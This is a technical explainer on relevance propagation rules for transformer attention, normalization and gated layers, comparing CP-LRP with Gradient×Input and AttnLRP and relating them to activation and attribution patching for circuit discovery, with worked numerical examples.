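# Relevance propagation rules for attention, normalization and gated layers in transformers, and their use in finding circuits

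## Relevance propagation, transformer layers and patching: the basics

Researchers use attribution methods to find which parts of a neural network and its input produced a given output score. In a language model, the score is usually a logit, the raw number the model computes for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting these numbers into probabilities. Researchers often use the difference between two logits instead, such as those for the singular and plural forms of a verb, because this cancels out anything that raises both equally.

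Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that passes a model's output score backward through the network, layer by layer, until each input has a share of it. In activation patching, the researcher replaces activations inside the network and records how the score changes. LRP began in explainable AI with image classifiers, while patching is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained model carries out. The two methods now overlap because LRP's rules can replace gradients in the fast approximations to patching.

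### Relevance and conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for classifiers that output one number per image, positive if the image contains, say, a cat. They wanted to write that number as a sum over pixels:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

Here $R_d$ is the relevance of pixel $d$, which is positive if the pixel is evidence for the cat and negative if it is evidence against it. More generally, relevance is the share of a chosen output score that the method assigns to one input, neuron or component.

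Conservation is the requirement that relevance sums to the same total at every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{d \in \text{layer } l+1} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d \in \text{layer } l} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

This lets us read each relevance score as a share of the logit. If the logit is 14 and a token has a relevance of 7, that token accounts for half of the logit.

A propagation rule passes relevance from one layer to the layer below by splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs. For a linear unit with output $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, Bach and colleagues split it in proportion to input times weight. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 2, the first input contributes 3 × 2 = 6, the second contributes 2 × (−1) = −2, and the output is 4. If this unit is the last one in the network, so that its relevance equals its output, the first input receives (6/4)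 × 4 = 6 and the second receives (−2/4) × 4 = −2. These shares add up to 4, and each is positive or negative according to whether the input raised or lowered the output.

Other splits also satisfy conservation. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 3 to the first input and 1 to the second. These shares still sum to 4, but the second input now appears to support an output that it lowered. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this kind to show that conservation guarantees neither a unique decomposition nor a meaningful one. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Competing rules for transformers can therefore all fit the framework, and the choice between them has to rest on other grounds.

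### The ε-rule and Gradient×Input

The proportional split has a numerical weakness. Change the second input of the same unit from 2 to 5.9, and the output becomes 6 − 5.9 = 0.1. If the unit has a relevance of 1, the inputs now receive 60 and −59. The total is still right, but two huge numbers that nearly cancel are of little use to anyone. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the output:

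$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With ε = 0.1 the two shares shrink to 30 and −29.5, which sum to 0.5, so ε has absorbed the other half of the relevance. In the first version of the unit, where the output was 4, the same ε only changes the shares from 6 and −2 to about 5.85 and −1.95. Practitioners choose ε much smaller than typical outputs so that it absorbs a negligible amount.

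A bias, the constant that many linear units add to their output, also receives some of the relevance. If the unit above has a bias of 1, its output and relevance become 5. The inputs still receive 6 and −2, which sum to 4, and the bias receives the remaining 1. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the total relevance of the input tokens therefore equals the logit exactly only when all the model's biases are zero. Setting the biases to zero and checking that the two are equal is a useful test of an implementation.

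Replacing a curved function with a straight line also introduces a bias term, even if the model itself has none. For example, the tangent to $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ is $6x - 9$, so the output of 9 is the sum of 18 from the input and −9 from the constant. This constant can absorb relevance or, as here, leave the input with more relevance than the output had.

Gradient×Input is a simpler attribution method. One computes the gradient of the output score with respect to each input, that is, how fast the score changes as the input changes, and multiplies it by the input:

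$$R(x_i) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the two-input unit without a bias, the gradients are the weights, so multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × (−1) = −2, the same as the ε-rule with ε = 0. The results also agree when more layers follow. For example, if the next layer halves the unit's output, the final score and the unit's relevance are both 2, and the proportional rule gives the inputs 3 and −1. The gradients of the final score are now 1 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the inputs also gives 3 and −1.

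Arras and colleagues give the general proof. If relevance at the output of a linear layer comes from Gradient×Input, then $R_j = z_j \cdot \partial f / \partial z_j$, and so $\partial f / \partial z_j = R_j / z_j$. The chain rule gives $\partial f / \partial x_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \cdot \partial f / \partial z_j$. Multiplying both sides by $x_i$ and substituting the first result gives the ε-rule with ε = 0. The equality holds even with a bias, because $z_j$ includes it on both sides. Without a bias, the shares also add up to the score. An ordinary backward pass, which every deep learning library already implements for training, can therefore compute the relevance with no fraction to stabilize.

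Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, turned this observation around. Gradient×Input amounts to a propagation rule for any differentiable layer with inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, linear or not:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j \frac{R_j}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

One can then check at each layer of a network whether the relevance going in equals the relevance coming out. The two are equal for linear layers without biases, but not for several of the layers typical of transformers.

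### Inside a transformer block

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position and sends these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its results to the vectors and otherwise leaves them alone, and this running sum is the residual stream. In models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 or Meta's Llama, a block computes

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

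Google's BERT instead normalizes after each addition. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the last position's vector with a learned vector for each word in the vocabulary, which gives that word's logit. LRP handles the additions easily by splitting relevance in proportion to the terms added. If one number in the stream is 3 and attention adds 1 to it, a relevance of 4 on the sum splits into 3 for the stream and 1 for attention.

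Attention moves information between positions. From the matrix $X$ of token vectors, each attention head computes queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$ with learned matrices, and then

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV, \qquad \text{softmax}_j(s) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The product of a query and a key is a matching score between two positions. The softmax turns each position's scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1, and the output at that position is the average of the values with these weights. For example, let a position have scores of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0 for two tokens. The softmax gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4. If the two values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. A layer runs many such heads side by side. The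 input tokens thus influence the output by two routes: through the values, which are the content that the head moves, and through the queries and keys, which determine how much of each value it moves.

Normalization layers keep the vectors at a steady scale. LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the two common versions, compute

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j - \text{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon_{\text{norm}}}}\,\gamma_j + \beta_j, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon_{\text{norm}}}}\,\gamma_j$$

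with learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The small $\epsilon_{\text{norm}}$ belongs to the model and has no connection with the ε-rule. Leave out the learned constants and give LayerNorm the vector (3, 1). The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the output is (1, −1). The vector (30, 10) has a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, and its output is (1, −1) as well. Multiplying the whole input by ten changes nothing, which is the purpose of the layer and also the source of its difficulty for gradient-based attribution.

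The last part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Its classic form is $W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 x)$. GELU and its close relative SiLU are smooth activation functions:

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x \cdot \Phi(x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Both let large positive numbers through almost unchanged and squash large negative ones to nearly zero: GELU maps 1 to 0.84 and −1 to −0.16. Each entry of $\text{GELU}(W_1 x)$ is a neuron, and when it is active the model adds that neuron's own weight vector from $W_2$ to the residual stream. Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP,

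$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_1 x\big)$$

in which $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One vector acts as a gate on the other, and both come from the same input.

The ε-rule needs fixed weights, which softmax, normalization and gating don't provide. Gradient×Input also double-counts relevance when two inputs are multiplied. For 2 × 3 = 6, it assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to the first factor and 3 × 2 = 6 to the second, so the total is 12 instead of 6. Attention contains such a product, weights times values, and so does the gated MLP.

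### Circuits and activation patching

Input relevance shows which words mattered to a model's output. Many researchers also want to know which internal components produced that output. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons. An edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first feeds directly into the second. A circuit is a small set of these components and connections that carries out a given behaviour.

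The standard task is indirect object identification. The model reads "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". A researcher pairs this original prompt with a patch prompt that swaps the roles, "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Ben". The score is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Ben".

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from the other prompt and measures the change in output. One runs the model on the patch prompt and stores the activation of, say, one attention head. Then one runs the model on the original prompt, overwrites that head's activation with the stored one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the score falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the head has an effect of −2. In symbols, for a component $n$, an original prompt $x$, a patch prompt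 $x'$, a model $M$ and a score $L$:

$$I(n) = L\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x')))\big) - L\big(M(x)\big)$$

The notation $\text{do}(\cdot)$ denotes overwriting an activation. An older technique sets the activation to zero instead. Patching in a value from a closely matched prompt has the advantage that later layers receive an activation the model actually produces on some input.

Activation patching measures the effect of an intervention directly, so it serves as the reference for the faster methods. However, it needs a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt pair, which means on the order of $n \times k$ passes for $k$ components and $n$ pairs (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). This takes little compute for whole layers but far more for neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes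 in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, where the same neuron at two positions counts as two nodes. At a thousand forward passes per second, patching every node for one prompt pair would take a month.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all these effects at once. It assumes that the score responds to each activation along a straight line, and multiplies the change in activation by the slope at the original prompt:

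$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial L(M(x))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x)}$$

For each prompt pair, attribution patching takes one forward pass per prompt to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for every component, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) applied the same estimate to edges and pruned the least important ones. Averaged over their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods that ran the real interventions.

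The formula is closely related to Gradient×Input, and when the patch activation is zero, the estimate is Gradient×Input with the sign reversed. This relation explains why one can replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does this under the name relevance patching.

The straight-line assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the score is the square of an activation that is 1 on the original prompt and 3 on the patch prompt. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but attribution patching gives (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. The missing 4 comes from the curvature of the function. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error in real models into a dominant quadratic part, like the one in this example, and a smaller remainder. Calculating the quadratic part takes only one further computation with second derivatives.

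Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate misses components that matter. One is saturation. When only a single key varies, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the matching score is 6 on the original prompt, giving an attention weight of 0.998, and the patch moves it to 0, where the weight is 0.5. The true change is about −0.5. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −0.015, about thirty times too small. For queries and keys, they recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use gradients only from the attention weights onward. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

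The other situation is cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimated total of 0.1, which would put the component far down any ranking. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averaging the absolute estimates.

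How often this happens depends on the model and the task, but the errors seem to be unevenly distributed across components. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the test error, and components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components with attribution patching, then running activation patching from the top of the list down. This removes false positives but does not recover important components that attribution patching ranked near the bottom.

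### Integrated gradients, sparse features and circuit faithfulness

Integrated gradients (IG) is the usual repair for curvature. Instead of one slope at the original activation, it averages the slopes at $T$ points on the straight path from the original activation to the patch activation:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\right|_{n(x) + \frac{t - 0.5}{T}(n(x') - n(x))}$$

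In the squared example with two steps, the midpoints are 1.5 and 2.5. The slopes there are 3 and 5, which average 4, so the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8, which is exactly right. If the slopes are taken at 2 and 3, the far ends of the two steps, the estimate is 10. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that a common implementation uses the ends, and that with midpoints the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, with no extra computation. IG needs a forward and a backward pass at every step. Ten steps are typical, as in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), and IG then takes roughly ten times as much computation as plain attribution patching.

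Circuits can also be made of features from a sparse autoencoder instead of heads or neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which people can often interpret. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct goes into an error node, which researchers have to keep in the graph. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

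To judge a circuit, one leaves it intact, replaces the activation of every other component with its average over many prompts, and measures the score. Circuit faithfulness is the share of performance that remains:

$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\emptyset)}{L(M) - L(\emptyset)}$$

Here $L(M)$ is the score of the full model, $L(C)$ the score with only the circuit intact, and $L(\emptyset)$ the score with everything averaged out. With scores of 3.0, 2.4 and 0.2, circuit faithfulness is 2.2/2.8, or 0.79. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the score. Completeness applies the same ratio to everything outside the circuit. A value near 0 is good, since it means the circuit leaves out little that affects the score.

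*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) shows why this measure matters. A circuit can share many nodes with a reference circuit and still fail to perform the task on its own. The paper compared circuits found with plain edge attribution patching and with its IG version. Both had many nodes in common with reference circuits from real interventions, but the IG circuits were more faithful.

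### Freeze the attention weights, or pass relevance through them

The attention head in the earlier example has weights 0.75 and 0.25, values 4 and 8, and an output of 5. Researchers disagree about how LRP should divide that 5. Ali and colleagues freeze the attention weights, treating them as constants in the backward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer, so the ε-rule applies and the two values receive 3 and 2. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) give half of the relevance to the weights and propagate it through the softmax to the queries and keys. Both methods treat the scale of the normalization layers as a constant, so they differ mainly in how they handle attention.

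Freezing the attention weights conserves relevance and is easy to implement, but it gives the query no relevance even though the query affects the output. If a different query had reversed the two weights, the output would have been 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 instead of 5. Propagating relevance through the softmax can capture this influence. But Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is equivalent to Gradient×Input for that layer, so some relevance is lost to a bias term. Where the softmax is saturated, the gradient is also close to zero and can understate the query's influence, as it does in attribution patching.

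Experiments have not settled the matter so far either. Arras and colleagues compared the two approaches on subject–verb agreement. Passing relevance through the softmax located the verb's subject more accurately in BERT and Llama 3, while freezing was more accurate in GPT-2. They could not explain why the model families differ.

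## Treating attention weights and normalization scales as constants

Ali and colleagues examined where Gradient×Input fails to conserve relevance in a transformer and found that attention heads and LayerNorm were the main sources of error. Their rule set, CP-LRP (CP stands for conservative propagation), changes the Gradient×Input backward pass only at these two components.

They also objected to gradients more generally, because how the output responds to tiny changes in an input can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to it. This difference is most extreme for LayerNorm.

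### How LayerNorm loses relevance

Multiplying the whole input of LayerNorm by ten leaves its output unchanged, as the vectors (3, 1) and (30, 10) showed. This is fatal for Gradient×Input, because its sum over all inputs equals the rate at which the output changes when every input grows by the same factor $t$:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \left.\frac{d}{dt} f(t\,x)\right|_{t=1}$$

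If scaling has no effect, this rate is zero, and the relevance of the inputs sums to zero however large the output is.

The small constant $\epsilon_{\text{norm}}$ in the denominator means that the cancellation is not quite complete. To see how much survives, split the layer into two steps, as Ali and colleagues do. The centering step subtracts the mean and gives $\tilde{x} = x - \text{E}[x]$. It is linear and has no constant, so it conserves relevance. The rescaling step divides by the scale. Multiplying $\tilde{x}$ by $t$ gives

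$$y_j(t) = \frac{t\,\tilde{x}_j}{\sqrt{t^2\,\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon_{\text{norm}}}}, \qquad \left.\frac{dy_j}{dt}\right|_{t=1} = y_j\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon_{\text{norm}}}\right)$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from the numerator. The fraction comes from the denominator, which grows along with the numerator and cancels nearly all of its effect. Multiplying by $\partial f / \partial y_j$ and summing over the outputs gives the conservation equation that Ali and colleagues prove:

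$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon_{\text{norm}}}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

The missing fraction of the relevance, $\text{Var}[x]/(\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon_{\text{norm}})$, goes to the bias term. Achtibat and colleagues report this fraction as 99% for a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon_{\text{norm}}$ of $10^{-6}$, but the formula gives 99.9999%.

For example, the input (3, −1, −2) has mean 0 and variance 14/3, so the scale is 2.160 and the output is (1.389, −0.463, −0.926). The score to explain is the first output, 1.389. Increasing the first input increases both the numerator and the scale, so the slope of the score with respect to that input is only 0.011. The table compares Gradient×Input on the full layer with the result when the scale stays fixed at 2.160.

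| Input | Slope, full layer | Gradient×Input | Slope, fixed scale | Share, fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.309 | 0.926 |
| −1 | −0.055 | 0.055 | −0.154 | 0.154 |
| −2 | 0.044 | −0.088 | −0.154 | 0.309 |
| Sum | | 0 | | 1.389 |

Gradient×Input sums to 0, so the bias term accounts for the entire first output, 1.389. When the scale is held constant, the first output is a linear function of the inputs, $(\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_3)/2.160$, and the shares add up to the output. The two negative inputs receive positive shares because they lower the mean, which the layer subtracts from the first input.

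GPT-2 and Llama apply a final normalization just before computing the logits. With Gradient×Input, the relevance propagated back through it already sums to almost zero, regardless of the logit's value.

In 2021, Elena Voita and co-authors redistributed the lost relevance in an LRP variant for machine translation. They kept the tangent and divided the bias term equally among the inputs. In the example, each input then gets an extra 0.463, and the shares become 0.496, 0.518 and 0.375. The total is right, but the input −1 now appears to be the most important cause of the first output. Achtibat and colleagues also describe a risk of numerical instability. An input of exactly zero still receives its part of the bias term, and the rule for the layer below then divides that relevance by zero or by a tiny ε.

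### How an attention head loses relevance

Attention heads are a problem because their weights depend on the same token vectors they multiply. Consider applying Gradient×Input to the output $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$ at one position, where $s_i$ are the scores and $a_i$ the attention weights.

The derivative of the output $o$ with respect to each value $v_i$ is $a_i$, so each value receives relevance $a_i v_i$. These terms already sum to $o$, so any relevance that the queries and keys receive is extra.

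The slope of the output with respect to a score is $a_i(v_i - o)$. Raising the score of token $i$ pulls the average toward its value, and this matters only if the value differs from the current average. Each score is a product of the query and a key, so multiplying a key by its gradient gives $s_i\, a_i (v_i - o)$. Summed over the keys, this is the covariance of scores and values, weighted by attention. The query goes into the same products and receives the same sum again, so the total is

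$$\sum_i R(v_i) + \sum_i R(k_i) + R(q) = o + 2\,\text{Cov}_a(s, v)$$

Ali and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for whole token sequences, assuming that the scores and the token vectors average to zero under the attention weights. The assumption is unnecessary because each of the two extra terms in their general equation is a covariance whatever the averages are. They expect the covariance to be nonzero in practice because the scores are a function of the token vectors.

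In the earlier example the scores were 1.10 and 0, the weights 0.75 and 0.25, the values 4 and 8, and the output 5. The covariance is 0.75 × 1.10 × (4 − 5), or −0.82, so Gradient×Input assigns a total of 5 − 1.65 = 3.35, and about a third of the relevance is missing. A second head with the same scores but the values 8 and 4 has an output of 7 and a covariance of +0.82, so Gradient×Input assigns 8.65, which is 1.65 more than the output.

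If the model adds the two heads, the score is 12. The total of Gradient×Input is also 12 because the two errors cancel, so checking the total would not reveal them. But the second head gets 72% of the relevance, although it contributed 58% of the score. Ali and colleagues note that when conservation is broken, an explanation can over- or underrepresent individual heads in this way.

### The two rules and their code

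CP-LRP removes both errors by freezing one quantity in each component. In the attention head it freezes the weights, and the proportional rule for linear layers then applies:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\, v_i}{\sum_{i'} A_{ji'}\, v_{i'}}\, R(o_j)$$

Here $j$ runs over the positions that read from token $i$, and the rule applies to each entry of the vectors separately. The values of the first head again receive 3 and 2, and those of the second receive 6 and 1. In LayerNorm, CP-LRP freezes the scale, and the same proportional rule gives

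$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of entries over which the layer averages. The scale appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, while LayerNorm in standard language models averages over the entries of a single token's vector. The algebra is the same in both cases.

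Nobody has to program these fractions. As the ε-rule with ε = 0 is Gradient×Input on a linear layer, it is enough to make the layers linear in the backward pass and then run ordinary Gradient×Input. In the PyTorch library, `detach()` returns the same numbers but blocks the gradient. The attention rule is

```python
O = A.detach() @ V
```

and the normalization rule is

```python
y = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / (x.var(-1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + eps).sqrt().detach()
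```

Treating attention weights and normalization scales as constants doesn't change the forward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. The backward pass has less to compute. On short movie reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation with this method, compared with 0.017 seconds for plain Gradient×Input.

The second line detaches the scale but not the mean. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which develops a game-theoretic attribution method, describes CP-LRP as holding the LayerNorm statistics fixed. Taken literally, that includes the mean, and freezing it would break conservation again. Adding 1 to every input of the example gives (4, 0, −1) and leaves the output at (1.389, −0.463, −0.926). With only the scale frozen, the shares of the first output still sum to 1.389. With the mean frozen as well, the first input receives 4/2.160 = 1.852 and the other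 two receive nothing, so the sum is too high by 0.463.

With both rules in place, conservation holds exactly in each of the two components:

$$\sum_i R(v_i) = \sum_j R(o_j), \qquad \sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j)$$

For the network as a whole, the relevance of the inputs equals the logit minus what the bias terms absorb, including the biases of linear layers and the learned offset $\beta$ that LayerNorm adds at the end. A smooth MLP activation function, such as GELU, also contributes to the difference, because CP-LRP keeps Gradient×Input for it.

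Ali and colleagues call their rule, CP-LRP, a locally linear expansion of the attention head, but it differs from the tangent at the present input. The tangent has the same slope as the head at that input but needs a constant to reach the right output. The frozen head used by CP-LRP reaches the right output without a constant, but its slope is wrong because it leaves out how the weights would change. This is a reasonable trade for a method meant to divide up a prediction, since the contributions add up to the output. In 2019, Leila Arras and co-authors had already frozen the gates of LSTMs, older recurrent networks in which numbers between 0 and 1 multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. They justified this theoretically, and it gave better explanations than gradient-based methods.

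Recent methods still use both rules. *Playing the network backward* mentions DAVE, a 2026 method that freezes the attention matrix and the LayerNorm statistics in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. *HiLRP* (2026), also for vision transformers, detaches the attention matrix and the LayerNorm denominator. It stops with an error if any normalization layer that computes statistics from its input still runs in its original form. This is a sensible precaution because, as the example above shows, a single missed layer can wipe out nearly all the relevance that passes through it.

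### A second derivation of the normalization rule

Ali and colleagues call their rules ad hoc because they chose them to conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues, who reject freezing the attention weights, derive the normalization rule using Deep Taylor Decomposition. This framework approximates each layer by a first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point and takes the relevance shares from the linear terms. The reference point can be chosen freely. Expanding around the input gives Gradient×Input, which fails for LayerNorm, so Achtibat and colleagues expand around zero.

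Leave centering aside, since it is linear, and write the rest of the layer as $f_j(x) = x_j / g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the scale. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{g(x)} - \frac{x_j}{g(x)^2}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

The second term is responsible for the cancellation. At $x = 0$ it vanishes because it contains the factor $x_j$, and the expansion becomes

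$$f_j(x) = \frac{x_j}{g(0)} + b_j$$

with a bias term $b_j$ that collects the approximation error. Only one input, $x_j$, appears on the right. If conservation is to hold, both parts have to go to this input, which gives the identity rule: the relevance passes through the division unchanged. The ε-rule then handles centering. In the example, the identity rule passes the 1.389 to the centered first entry, and the ε-rule splits it into 0.926, 0.154 and 0.309, the same shares as before. RMSNorm, the version that Llama uses, has no centering, so there the identity rule is the entire rule apart from the learned factor $\gamma$, which does not change the shares.

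The derivation is weaker than it may look, because the expansion is useless as an approximation of the layer. With $\epsilon_{\text{norm}} = 10^{-6}$, $g(0)$ is 0.001, so the linear term gives 3,000 for the first output, and the bias term must add about −2,999 to reach 1.389. The identity rule follows only because each output depends on a single input at zero, so that input receives all of the error. The derivation does show that the rule fits the framework from which Achtibat and colleagues derive their other rules.

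The two camps agree on this rule. Achtibat and colleagues list the identity rule for normalization in their own method, in CP-LRP and in a 2021 method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. They also accept that the linear version of a function that maps zero to zero should not contain a constant. They don't apply this principle to the softmax, because it turns a row of $N$ zero scores into weights of $1/N$. They argue that its linear version should contain a constant, and their attention rules follow from this.

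### The experiments of 2022

Ali and colleagues tested their rules on models that were small even at the time. For text, they trained classifiers with word embeddings from pretrained BERT models on movie reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), tweets labelled for emotion, hate speech or sentiment, and utterances from dialogues (Meld-S and Semaine). The classifiers were 81.3% accurate on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB. For graphs, they trained two Graphormers (graph transformers) with two layers each. One recognized handwritten MNIST digits cut into patches, with 97.2% accuracy, and the other predicted whether a molecule inhibits the enzyme BACE-1.

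They first checked conservation by comparing the output score with the sum of relevance over the input embeddings on SST-2 and MNIST. CP-LRP's sums followed the output closely, with small deviations that they attributed to biases in the linear layers. Gradient×Input's sums did not follow the output, and on MNIST they were almost anticorrelated with it, tending to fall as the model's score rose.

Then they ran two perturbation tests. In the activation test, one starts from an empty input (for text, a row of placeholder tokens) and adds the real tokens back, the most relevant first. The probability of the correct class should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. To see which rule does the work, they also tried each one alone:

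| Data | Gradient×Input | Attention rule only | Normalization rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |
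| BACE | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

The two rules together score highest on all nine datasets, ahead of the methods built on attention weights, the best of which, by Chefer and co-authors, scored 0.821 on SST-2. Almost all of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule. Averaged over the nine datasets, the two rules together add 0.055 to the score of Gradient×Input, while the LayerNorm rule alone adds 0.049 and the attention rule alone adds 0.009. On IMDB, the attention rule alone scores lower than Gradient×Input.

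The other perturbation test, pruning, removes tokens starting with the least relevant and measures how far the output drifts from its original value, so lower is better. On SST-2 the drift was 2.10 for Gradient×Input, 2.02 with the attention rule, 1.78 with the normalization rule and 1.56 with both. The combination again gave the best result on every dataset. The attention rule alone was slightly worse than Gradient×Input on three of the nine datasets. On one of them, BACE, these two methods did worse than removing nodes in random order.

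The paper is therefore strong evidence for freezing the normalization scale but much weaker evidence for freezing the attention weights, which is still disputed. Its table compares freezing the weights with Gradient×Input, which double-counts relevance. It does not include a rule that propagates relevance through the weights and conserves it, because AttnLRP did not exist yet. Later tests on larger language models do compare the two treatments.

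On MNIST, Gradient×Input ranked the patches almost as well as CP-LRP (0.942 against 0.948), even though the sums of its scores were nearly anticorrelated with the output, which is a severe failure of conservation. Perturbation tests measure only the order of the inputs, so a method can do well on them even when the sizes of its scores are meaningless. The argument from conservation therefore matters most to someone who wants to read a score as a share of the logit.

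Ali and colleagues also gave an example of that kind of use. They took a public version of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, and computed how much each name in the reviews pushed the output toward positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the prediction most strongly toward positive, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that pushed it most strongly toward negative. Unlike counts of how often a name appears in positive reviews, relevance separates the name's contribution from that of the words around it. For attention, however, that contribution includes only the content that heads copied from the name and omits any effect the name had on where the heads attended.

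### What queries and keys lose

That gap arises because the rule treats attention weights as constants, so no relevance reaches the keys or the queries. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that a softmax rule would have no relevance to propagate, because none reaches the weights.

Reversing the weights of the first head raised its output from 5 to 7. Suppose this reversal depends on a single token, which acts purely as a switch. CP-LRP divides the 7 into 1 and 6 for the two values. The weights affect this division, so a value that the head attends to strongly receives more relevance, but the switch token receives none, even though it caused the strong attention.

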